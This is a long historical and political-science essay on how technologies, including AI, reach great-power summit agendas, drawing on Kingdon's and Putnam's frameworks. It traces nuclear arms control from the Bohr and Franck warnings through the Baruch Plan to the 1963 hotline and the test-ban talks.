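# How AI enters great-power summit diplomacy and arms-control agendas

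## How a technology reaches national leaders

A summit is a meeting between heads of state or government. When American presidents have met the leaders of the Soviet Union, Russia or China, they have talked mostly about wars, borders, trade and the general state of relations. Technology comes up less often because engineers normally agree on standards, regulators license products, and mid-level diplomats negotiate over what crosses a border. Nuclear weapons are the best-known exception, and artificial intelligence (AI) is among the latest.

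A technology becomes a leader-level issue when leaders discuss it and it appears in the official texts of their meeting. Talks between officials, however senior, do not meet this standard. A few leader-level issues have become subjects of arms control, meaning agreed limits on the number, type, testing, deployment or use of weapons. How far an issue advances depends first on the people who prepare the meeting.

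### How officials make a summit agenda

Officials do most of the work of a summit before the leaders arrive. The Group of Seven (G7), the yearly meeting of large industrial democracies, has a regular system for this, which *G7 Governance* traces to 1977, when the Carter administration pushed for a more formal summit. *G7 Governance* describes a year of preparation in which hundreds of people choose topics and look for consensus, with each leader's personal representative, or "sherpa", at the centre. Presidents and prime ministers very rarely have to negotiate anything themselves at the summit, according to The Independent. But a diplomat who knows these meetings says in DW's *Behind the scenes* that some room for compromise should be left for the summit itself.

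Washington and Beijing have no such fixed routine, and each US administration sets up its own. A summit between them still usually takes hundreds of calls and meetings, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Unpacking the Trump-Xi Summit*. Sarah Beran, who led White House preparations for several of President Joe Biden's meetings with Xi Jinping, told The Wire China around March 2026 that a negotiating channel, several sessions, leverage and designated negotiators are needed before a summit.

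Which officials handle talks between two governments affects which topics reach their leaders. Biden's national security adviser dealt with Foreign Minister Wang Yi, and the resulting summits produced agreements on narcotics and military communications. By Beran's account, the only working channel below the presidents in President Donald Trump's second term was an economic one, between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, and there was almost no high-level conversation about AI safety. Patrick and Magnier (2026) reported in *China, US confirm Seoul trade talks days before Trump-Xi summit in Beijing* that the two sides held a round of talks in Paris in March, a video call in April and a last round in South Korea before the Beijing summit of May 2026. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) listed tariffs, semiconductors, rare earths, agriculture, aerospace, energy and the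 Iran conflict as topics for the last round, but not AI.

In each round of talks, officials settle some items, drop others and pass the rest up to the next level. Detailed technical matters seldom reach the leaders. The Stanley Center's *Chicago Presummit 2012 Policy Memo* (2012), written around a NATO summit, places them among the matters that leaders generally delegate. For the G20, the Stanley Center (2011) suggested weighing the diplomatic effort a topic requires against the progress likely to result. The final agenda can be very short. Ahead of the May 2026 meeting, Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026) identified only three concrete American aims (rare-earth supplies, a board of trade and Chinese purchases), compared with a long list of disputes.

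Two kinds of business reach leaders after this sorting. The first is a dispute that officials cannot settle because only the leader has the authority to make the concession. The second is a deliverable, an agreement or announcement that officials prepare in advance so that leaders have a result to show from the summit.

The structure of the Chinese government may be another reason to raise a technology with national leaders. In Pekingology's *Behind the Scenes of U.S.-China Summitry* (2025), a podcast episode from CSIS, a Washington research institute, Beran explained that each Chinese ministry controls only its own field. When the Americans wanted action on the chemicals used to make fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, the foreign ministry could not give orders to the police ministry, which has equal rank. The whole bureaucracy acted only once a meeting with Xi was approaching. A dual-use technology,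 one with both civilian and military uses, also falls under several ministries, so it may need a summit even when the two countries have little disagreement about it.

Time is also short. A US state visit to China involves moving about 900 people, and Beran warned in the US-China Business Council's *Trump-Xi Summit* that logistics begin to dominate preparations six weeks to two months before the date.

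Some summits do not follow this pattern. A participant in the 2013 meeting between Barack Obama and Xi at Sunnylands, California, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, recalled a rare and fairly unscripted conversation about substantive issues. Magnier (2026), in *Trump-Xi summit preparations falter as planning gaps unsettle Beijing*, reported that less than six weeks before the expected date of the 2026 Beijing summit, analysts and former officials were complaining of sparse contacts and inadequate planning. Thin preparation leaves fewer finished deliverables, but it also lets a president raise a subject that no agency has cleared. Beran expected the thin preparation to make Beijing nervous but also to give it an opening, since a word from Trump could reverse American policy overnight.

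### Four levels of result

After a summit, each government publishes its own account, called a readout. American and Chinese officials used to negotiate one joint statement line by line. Under Obama this went on until three or four in the morning for days, Beran recalled on Pekingology. Biden's officials moved to separate statements and negotiated only the passages that recorded an agreement. Differences between the two readouts are therefore worth reading closely. Beran told the US-China Business Council that after Trump and Xi met in October 2025, the two governments described their deal on rare-earth export licences differently, and that a week later the White House changed its text without announcing it.

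The weakest result is a mention in a readout, the official summary of a meeting. When Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, both governments said they intended to talk about AI risk and safety, but neither accepted any limits.

A joint political statement goes further because both leaders endorse the same words. At Geneva in 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", though the declaration did not oblige either side to give up any weapons.

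A communication channel gives officials a way to reach each other in a crisis. The classic example is the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported a recent example in September 2026, a US-China channel for AI incidents. Diplomats call such a channel a confidence-building measure, meaning a step that lowers the risk of one side misreading the other without limiting either side's capabilities.

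A binding treaty restricts what the parties may build or do. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, for example, limited missile defences. Such treaties usually depend on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. In the United States, they also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

This order ranks results by how firmly they bind, not by how useful they are. A channel that officials use may do more good than a treaty that one party later leaves. Published texts also leave out understandings that leaders sometimes reach but never announce, which outsiders can only infer from leaks and changes in behaviour.

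### Kingdon: why an issue comes up when it does

Governments cannot attend to every problem they face. In a 1984 book on American policymaking, the political scientist John Kingdon used three "streams" to explain which problems get attention. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises the problem stream as conditions that people have come to see as needing government action, the policy stream as proposals that experts work out and compare, and the politics stream as elections, lobbying and shifts in public mood. The three run largely independently, and an issue gets onto the agenda when they meet in a brief "policy window". The window may be opened by a crisis or by a "policy entrepreneur", a person or group that works across the streams and seizes the chance to promote an issue.

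We can therefore expect leaders to ignore a technological danger for years, even when specialists understand it well, and then take it up suddenly. They will probably take up a proposal that already exists, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design a new solution (Cairney and Zahariadis 2016). Most policy windows close unused. If no proposal is ready when a shock occurs, it will probably lead to little more than a mention in a readout.

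Signé reviews later work that filled gaps in the scheme. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained periods of little policy change by "policy monopolies", stable arrangements that control how people define an issue and who decides it. A standards body or a weapons laboratory can hold such a monopoly over a technology until outsiders break it. Herweg and colleagues split Kingdon's window in two. Advocates attach a proposal to a problem in the first window, but politicians must still bring the proposal to a decision in the second. They may fail, just as leaders can discuss a technology at a summit without reaching an agreement.

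The scheme is loose enough that a historian can, in hindsight, find three converging streams behind almost any decision. It also describes a single government, whereas a summit agreement needs windows to open in two capitals at about the same time.

### Putnam: what leaders are able to agree

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described a leader as playing at two tables at once. At Level I, the leader bargains with foreign counterparts. At Level II, the leader needs the consent of people at home, such as legislators, ministries, interest groups, and sometimes the armed forces. That consent may be a Senate vote or something much less formal, so the model also covers one-party states.

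The central concept is the win-set, the set of all Level I agreements that would each win enough support at Level II if the only alternative were no agreement. Two governments can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap. A president who can show that the Senate will accept nothing more gets better terms, but if the win-set is so small that the overlap disappears, the talks fail. A small win-set also raises the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a leader means to keep a promise but cannot get it through at home. The size of the win-set depends heavily on how much people would lose without an agreement, because those who would lose little will turn down most deals.

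Division at home can make it easier to reach agreement abroad. Suppose a leader needs majority consent at home for either of two possible agreements, A and B. If 45 percent would accept only A, 45 percent only B, and 10 percent either, each agreement has 55 percent support, and the leader can sign whichever the other side prefers. If 90 percent would accept only A and 10 percent either, the leader can sign only A.

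Putnam's main case was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national output, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and the United States promised to lift price controls on domestic oil by the end of 1980. A faction within each government already wanted the measure but had been too weak to get it. Foreign pressure enabled these factions to prevail, and the governments carried out nearly everything they had pledged.

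Arms control is less promising. Putnam classed the US-Soviet SALT talks on strategic weapons as an issue on which domestic groups want much the same thing and disagree mainly about how much risk of deadlock to accept to get it. On such issues, domestic opposition comes mostly from hard-liners who can block a deal. He also judged that foreign pressure is more likely to backfire when it comes from an adversary. Rivals are therefore likely to sign few treaties and rely more on statements and communication channels, which need no Senate vote. Treaties are likely mainly where both sides fear the consequences of having none.

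### Six ways onto the agenda

Kingdon and Putnam describe how agendas and bargains work in general. Six narrower mechanisms may explain why a particular technology reached national leaders, and each leaves evidence that a historian can look for.

*Warnings by scientists and other experts* alert a leader to a danger or an opportunity that politicians have not yet noticed. Signé cites work on "problem brokers", people who frame a condition as a public problem, which takes persistence, credibility and access. If a warning prompted the leader's interest, it should have come first, and the leader or close aides should refer to it.

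*A shock or near-disaster* shows leaders a danger they had discounted. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* calls such sudden, rare and harmful events "focusing events". They do not automatically create an opportunity for policy change. Thomas Birkland found that their effect varies with the setting, and it helps if the cause is clear, the public already cares and organised groups are ready to act. Evidence that an event changed policy must include a change soon after it, though timing alone does not prove the link.

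*Shared vulnerability* exists when neither side can protect itself alone, however much it spends. In Putnam's framework, both sides are worse off without an agreement. Fear on only one side does not qualify, because it gives the other side an advantage. The best evidence of shared vulnerability is each government's judgement that a purely national defence would fail.

*Public or third-country pressure* comes from voters, campaigners or governments that are not party to the negotiations. Before the Woodside summit, American officials persuaded Mexico and other countries to raise the issue of fentanyl chemicals with Beijing, and Beran told The Wire China that their pressure was critical to China's decision to act. In research that Signé describes, Schiff found that public attention to AI on social media influenced the US Congress's agenda when people discussed economics, but not when they discussed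 ethics.

With *commercial or technological leverage*, one side has a technology the other wants, and the leaders trade access to it for something else, perhaps without mentioning its dangers. The Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026) urged Trump to keep American leverage on technology and not exchange it for short-term stability, a warning that makes sense only if such an exchange is possible. The evidence to look for is what the other side gave or demanded in return.

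*A leader's own interest or need for a result* can be enough to put a subject on the agenda. Putnam lists three motives: better standing at home, the chance to enact a policy the leader already favours but cannot otherwise get through, and the leader's own view of the national interest. An approaching summit strengthens all three, because there have to be results to announce. This mechanism is at work where the leader pushes the subject before officials do, or where the push ends when the leader leaves office.

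Several of these may operate together, as when experts supply a proposal that a shock later makes urgent. The order of events and the leaders' stated reasons are then the only guide to whether the proposal or the shock mattered more.

### The trap of studying only successes

Experts warn about some technologies that no president ever discusses, so a warning alone is not enough to get a president to discuss a technology. Anyone who studied only the technologies that reached presidents could miss this, because they might well find expert warnings behind every one.

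Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly choosing cases by their outcome can mislead. Scholars had studied a handful of fast-growing economies, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept labour under tight control, and many of the scholars concluded that repressing labour helped growth. Geddes scored countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries, higher repression went with faster growth and accounted statistically for 56 percent of the variation in growth. In a much wider sample of developing countries, the figure fell to 7 percent and the relationship was slightly negative. The East Asian sample was misleading because growth there was unusually high, so choosing countries by region was close to choosing them by success.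 A study of how technologies reach national leaders would have the same fault if it compared only superpower weapons, since weapons are the technologies that superpower leaders are most likely to discuss.

The cases that follow therefore include failure and delay. Engineers and regulators have run telecommunications for most of its history, and diplomats well below the level of presidents spent years on autonomous weapons. Some agreements that leaders did reach later broke down. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, notes that arguments about bias often get stuck on what exactly the researcher is explaining. This comparison has two outcomes to explain, a technology's arrival on the leaders' agenda and an agreement that lasts, and they may well have different causes. A few hand-picked cases can show that a mechanism is not sufficient, if it was present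 and the leaders did nothing, or that it is not necessary, if they acted without it, but such cases cannot measure how often it works.

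## Nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1963

During the Second World War the United States built the first atomic bombs in a secret programme, the Manhattan Project, with British and Canadian help. In August 1945 it dropped two on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Governments then tried for about a year to put atomic energy under international control, and failed. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain reached a much smaller agreement, a ban on nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the two superpowers opened a direct line between their capitals for emergencies.

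The wartime leaders knew the bomb was important, since they had ordered and paid for it, but scientists had to tell them that other countries would build it too.

### Scientists approach the leaders, 1944 and 1945

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England how far the atomic bomb project had gone. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, later described Bohr's efforts in lectures printed in The New York Review of Books. Bohr expected the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union to break down and an arms race to follow. He wanted President Franklin Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, to talk privately to Joseph Stalin while the two countries were still allies and before anyone had a bomb. They would discuss shared responsibility for the weapon and what Bohr called an open world, in which no country could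 hide anything that threatened the others. By March 1945 he was warning that if the Americans waited until they were far ahead, their approach to the Soviets would look like coercion.

Early in 1944, Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter explained Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt, who sent an encouraging word to London. Bohr's meeting with Winston Churchill that May went badly. Churchill bickered with his own scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr could hardly speak. In a July 1944 memorandum, which he later made public in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), Bohr wrote that "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". Roosevelt met him in August, and Bohr left hopeful.

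Three weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park and initialled a short record of their conversation. The State Department's documentary series, *Foreign Relations of the United States* (FRUS), reproduces part of it in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, with a marginal note correcting the date from 18 to 19 September. They rejected telling the world about the project and agreed to keep it in the utmost secrecy. Few experts have had better access to leaders than Bohr, but that access had brought him under suspicion. A further paragraph, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, ordered enquiries into him to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Oppenheimer thought the two leaders had misunderstood Bohr, who had proposed a private talk with Stalin rather than a public announcement.

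Scientists in Chicago tried again a year later through official channels. A committee of seven under the physicist James Franck completed its report on 11 June 1945. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not protect itself alone. Secrecy would fail because Soviet scientists already understood the basic physics. Monopolizing the world's uranium would fail too, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and surely had some. A larger stockpile would not stop a surprise attack. The report estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little over four years after the report.

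The committee concluded that only mistrust stood in the way of an agreement, and that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would increase that mistrust. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. It also argued that even if an agreement was impossible, the United States should delay the start of an arms race by not revealing that the weapon worked.

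A panel of senior scientists that included Oppenheimer disagreed. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the panel doubted that any technical test would persuade Japan to surrender, and on 21 June the Interim Committee, which advised the secretary of war, sided with it. But the committee accepted that the president should raise the subject with Stalin at the Potsdam summit in July. There, President Harry Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and remarked that the United States had a powerful new weapon. Oppenheimer commented that this "was carrying casualness rather far." By Truman's account, Stalin wished him luck. Soviet spies had already reported on the project, so Stalin probably learned little.

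### From a declaration to a plan

On 15 November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, issued a joint declaration on atomic energy (Truman Library 1945). They gave three reasons for international action: the new weapons were more destructive than any before them, there was no adequate military defence against them, and no single nation could keep a monopoly of them. They offered to exchange basic science at once with any country that did the same. But they withheld details of the industrial uses of atomic energy, which largely require the same methods as bomb-making, until there were "effective enforceable safeguards". They also wanted a United Nations commission to work in stages, with each stage building confidence for the next. They did not consult the Soviet government before setting these terms.

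Secretary of State James Byrnes took the proposal to Moscow in December. Oppenheimer recalled that Byrnes was afraid the Soviets would ask him how to make a bomb, but they were less eager to discuss the subject than he was. On 27 December Byrnes and his British and Soviet counterparts, Ernest Bevin and Vyacheslav Molotov, jointly proposed the commission, and the UN General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946. An American policy paper in the Office of the Historian's Foreign Relations of the United States series argued for moving quickly because the American lead would shrink with time.

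The United States now needed a plan to put before the commission. Byrnes gave the task to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee hired five consultants, including Oppenheimer. Their leader was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The result, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

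The consultants unanimously rejected a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, the obvious solution and the first they considered. Peaceful and military uses of atomic energy share most of their steps, so inspectors would have to watch every step from the mine onwards and judge what the operators intended. One type of uranium plant alone would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists and perhaps students. They would also have to know as much as the people they were inspecting, because nobody can look for a factory without knowing the principle it works on. The consultants doubted that such able people would want a policing job.

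The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed international ownership instead. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controls uranium controls atomic energy. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the material, run the dangerous plants itself and license the harmless work. Inspection would be much simpler because only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so a national government caught running one would have broken the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The Authority's plants would stand in several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have warning and could respond.

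The consultants knew that moving to this system was risky. They wanted the Authority to begin with uranium but left most of the order and timing to negotiation, because they thought timing might affect whether countries accepted the controls but not whether the controls worked. They also reassured Americans that if the plan collapsed halfway, the main plants would still be on American soil. Acheson's committee added that the United States would not have to stop making bombs at the start.

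### The Baruch Plan and the deadlock over sequence

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the international Authority and added penalties for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He argued that enforcement had to be quick because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The US Energy Department's history, published by OSTI, its technical information office, calls enforcement Baruch's one major change. The consultants had deliberately left it out to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union.

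Baruch also specified that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a *Draft international convention* that reversed this order. Countries would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons. They would also destroy all stocks within three months of ratification, according to a declassified American chronology held by ICAAD, a human rights organisation. The chronology also records that the Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto over any control system. When other delegates asked how the ban would work, Gromyko pointed to existing conventions against poison gas, according to *Soviet's Proposal*, a press report of the time on Papers Past.

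Either sequence would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would open its territory to foreign surveyors and hand over its uranium while the United States still had bombs. If the system then broke down, the Americans would keep their lead and also know where Soviet mines and factories were. Under Gromyko's, the United States would destroy the world's only atomic bombs with no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Stalin had in fact ordered a crash programme to do so in August 1945. Smaller steps could have spread the risk but not removed it, because neither side could take back what it had disclosed.

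The Soviet position moved a little. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, examines Stalin's cables with Molotov. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, complained that his delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov suggested accepting permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. But these bodies would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union presumably still had its veto.

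At the end of December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and no state ever had to carry out the plan.

Historians disagree about whether Baruch's plan was a serious offer. A sceptical article from Los Alamos National Laboratory portrays Truman as unwilling to give up American weapons without guarantees, and as choosing Baruch because he trusted him to defend American interests. An American analyst writing at the time, whose paper is in the ICAAD archive, also saw the difficulty. He wrote that no control plan would win general acceptance if it abolished the veto, and that few states would trust the United States with its stockpile in the meantime. By contrast, the Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005)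 calls the plan revolutionary, and it is hard to think of another country with a monopoly on a decisive weapon that offered to hand the whole industry to an international body.

The Soviet evidence makes the American terms look less decisive. Holloway finds that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Milder terms would therefore probably have failed too. In Putnam's language, the two sides' win-sets, meaning the agreements each could accept at home, did not overlap. We cannot know whether Truman and the Senate would have kept their side of the bargain, because Stalin never accepted the American terms. Most likely, the Americans meant the offer, on terms that protected their lead, and had good reason to expect a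 refusal.

### Fallout and the idea of a test ban

The next agreement dealt with a narrower question, nuclear testing. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Pacific. It yielded 15 megatons, though its designers had expected 8. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified records from the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, includes a military study from that May which found that such a bomb could contaminate about 5,000 square miles at levels dangerous to human life. Bravo's fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation contributed to the death of one of its crew.

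Fallout from nuclear tests gave countries without the weapons a direct grievance against those that had them. On 2 April 1954 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing, even if talks on the weapons themselves took longer. His proposal separated testing from disarmament, which the Baruch Plan had treated together. A test ban would leave every existing bomb in place, so neither side would have to disarm first.

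Public pressure brought the idea of halting nuclear tests to President Dwight Eisenhower, who liked it, partly for the sake of appearances. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May 1954. But Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the bombs, wanted to keep testing, and so did senior Pentagon officials. Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them, and nothing happened for four years.

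In July 1955, at the Geneva summit, the first meeting of American and Soviet leaders since Potsdam, Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. Open Skies, as the proposal became known, was a confidence-building measure that would have made a surprise attack harder to prepare without limiting any weapons. The Soviet Union had more to lose from the exchange, because secrecy was one of its main military assets, while foreigners could already learn a great deal about American bases from maps and newspapers. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, dismissed Open Skies as espionage. A year later the United States began photographing the Soviet Union without permission from high-flying U-2 aircraft.

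### The experts at Geneva and the collapse at Paris

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was halting its tests, which put Eisenhower under great pressure to respond. He now had his own science advisers, whose standing had risen after the Soviet satellite Sputnik. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had just told him that the United States would be ahead in nearly every class of weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would favour it. The panel also said that monitoring stations, overflights and visits to suspicious sites could detect all but small underground tests.

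Eisenhower, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, then agreed to have scientists study how to detect nuclear tests. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer and studied four methods: sampling the air for radioactive debris, listening for sound waves, recording tremors in the ground, and picking up electromagnetic signals. The experts concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests of one kiloton or more, and nine in ten underground tests of at least five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when inspectors could visit a site. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did the same. Negotiations on a permanent ban opened on 31 October.

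The scientific agreement lasted about four months. US Air Force analysts studied underground tests that autumn and concluded that telling a small explosion from an earthquake would be much harder than the experts had thought. When the Americans presented this in Geneva in January 1959, the Soviet delegates called it a diversion. They were right to doubt the figures, because the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Its work was so secret that the error took years to come out. Meanwhile Edward Teller, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that a country could cheat by muffling the shock of an underground explosion.

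The Soviet delegation at first wanted what amounted to a veto over inspections on its territory. In a May 1959 letter to Eisenhower, Khrushchev proposed that the parties fix a yearly number of inspections in advance, so that nobody would have to vote on each one. He did not name a number but thought it need not be large. American officials were considering 100 a year.

By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a test ban, with a temporary halt to the small underground tests that they could not reliably detect. They left the leaders to settle the number of inspections each year and the length of the halt at the Paris summit in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 aircraft sent to take the kind of photographs over its territory that Open Skies would have provided. The incident caused the summit to collapse before the leaders reached either question, and the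 best chance of a test ban was lost. Both sides resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and exploded more than 200 devices by the end of 1962.

### The Cuban missile crisis and the hotline

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced this publicly on 22 October, and for the next six days he and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, negotiated through a system built for ordinary diplomacy. Messages travelled over commercial lines to the embassies, according to a New York Times report quoted by Dead Presidents Daily (2007), a history blog. Staff then had to decode, translate and deliver them, which often took hours. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October, which hinted at a settlement, took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. A tougher message followed the next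 morning, before Kennedy had answered, and his advisers had to guess which one still applied. To save time, Khrushchev announced over Moscow radio that he would withdraw the missiles.

Slow messages had not caused the crisis, but both leaders had just experienced the danger they posed, and fixing it cost almost nothing. American and Soviet delegates signed a memorandum on a direct link in Geneva on 20 June 1963. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* records that the Americans wanted to reserve the link mainly for emergencies that moved too fast for normal diplomacy. The link opened on 30 August.

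The hotline was a pair of teleprinter circuits, not a red telephone, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*. It printed typed messages at each end. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated. Writing avoided the risk of mishearing an interpreter and gave leaders time to think before they replied. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup.

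Both ends of the hotline used the same Norwegian encryption machine, which took its key from punched paper tape. A teleprinter turns each letter into five binary digits. The machine compared these with five random digits on the tape and sent a 0 where the two matched and a 1 where they differed. If the letter was 10110 and the key 01100, the machine sent 11010. At the far end, an identical tape reversed the process and restored 10110. As long as the key is random, secret and never reused, an eavesdropper can learn nothing from the coded text. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy, so neither had to show the other its secret codes. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024) describes a stamp on the side of each roll that would no longer line up if a spy had unrolled the tape to copy it.

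Neither Washington nor Moscow has published a full record of how it used the hotline. The best-documented case is the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson used the hotline to explain that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war. There are also accounts of the hotline's use during the Indian-Pakistani war of 1971, the Middle East war of 1973 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Fax machines replaced the teleprinters in 1988 and e-mail followed in 2008, according to Electrospaces (2012), a website on secure communications.

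### The quarrel over inspections

The Cuban crisis also revived the test-ban talks. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that, with the crisis over, they could solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. He again accepted inspections on Soviet soil, which his government had rejected outright a year earlier. The two sides now agreed on inspections in principle but still disagreed on how many to allow.

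| Period | United States: inspections a year | Soviet Union: inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1959 | Officials consider about 100 | "No large number" |
| Early 1960s | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 8 to 10 at first; Kennedy would consider 6 or even 5 | 2 or 3 |

The American figures came from a rule that Arthur Dean, the chief US negotiator, set out in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. The United States wanted to inspect one in every five tremors that instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists counted at most 60 such tremors a year on their territory, which meant twelve inspections a year. American scientists thought there might be 100, which meant twenty. Better instruments later allowed the Americans to ask for fewer inspections.

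The chance of catching a secret test depended heavily on how many inspections were allowed each year. Suppose there are 60 unexplained tremors in a year, ten of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. With twelve visits, they have about a 91 percent chance of visiting at least one test site. With three, the chance is about 43 percent. Real inspectors would do better because they would pick the most suspicious tremors, and a government might well hesitate to cheat even at 43 percent. If there is only one secret test, however, the chance falls to 20 percent with twelve visits and 5 percent with three. Dean had a more practical objection to a quota of two or three. He thought the United States would always keep one visit in reserve and would face a great debate over using each of the others.

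A misunderstanding about the number of inspections made things worse. Khrushchev believed that Dean had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that the Americans would accept between two and four, so he thought he was meeting their terms. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten (*Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, 1963). Dean wrote three months later that Kuznetsov had reminded him of an earlier remark about a "small" number of inspections, and that he had then explained what "small" meant. Dean had his reputation to defend by then, so his account does not settle who was at fault. Khrushchev answered on 7 January that he considered inspection unnecessary and had offered two or three visits only for the sake of agreement, and he did not raise his offer.

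Neither side could easily compromise on the number of inspections. Khrushchev often said that more than three would amount to spying, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In his memoirs he also objected that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. His suspicion of spying had some basis, since Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. Kennedy promised to keep inspection separate from spying, but he also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where conservative Republicans had long demanded a watertight system.

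### A ban that needed no inspectors

All these inspections were meant to establish whether a tremor was an earthquake or an underground test. Countries could detect tests elsewhere without inspections. An explosion in the atmosphere releases radioactive debris that the wind carries across borders, where other countries can collect it from the air. Sound waves and electromagnetic signals also travel far beyond the test site. A treaty that banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water would let each side check on the other from outside, so they would not have to agree on a number of inspections.

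The idea was several years old. John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss at the Atomic Energy Commission, urged it in January 1959, but Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought it politically impossible. Eisenhower offered a version that April, as did Kennedy in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev refused each time, holding out for a complete ban until he changed his mind in the early summer of 1963.

By mid-1963 the Cuban crisis had frightened both governments, and talks on a complete test ban had stalled. On 10 June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any American president since Roosevelt. Both leaders also wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s and was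 especially worried about China, while the Soviet government feared a West German bomb. Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with Beijing, and the American envoy Averell Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to use a treaty to isolate the Chinese. Kennedy had told Harriman to explore joint action against China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev did not respond to Harriman's hints.

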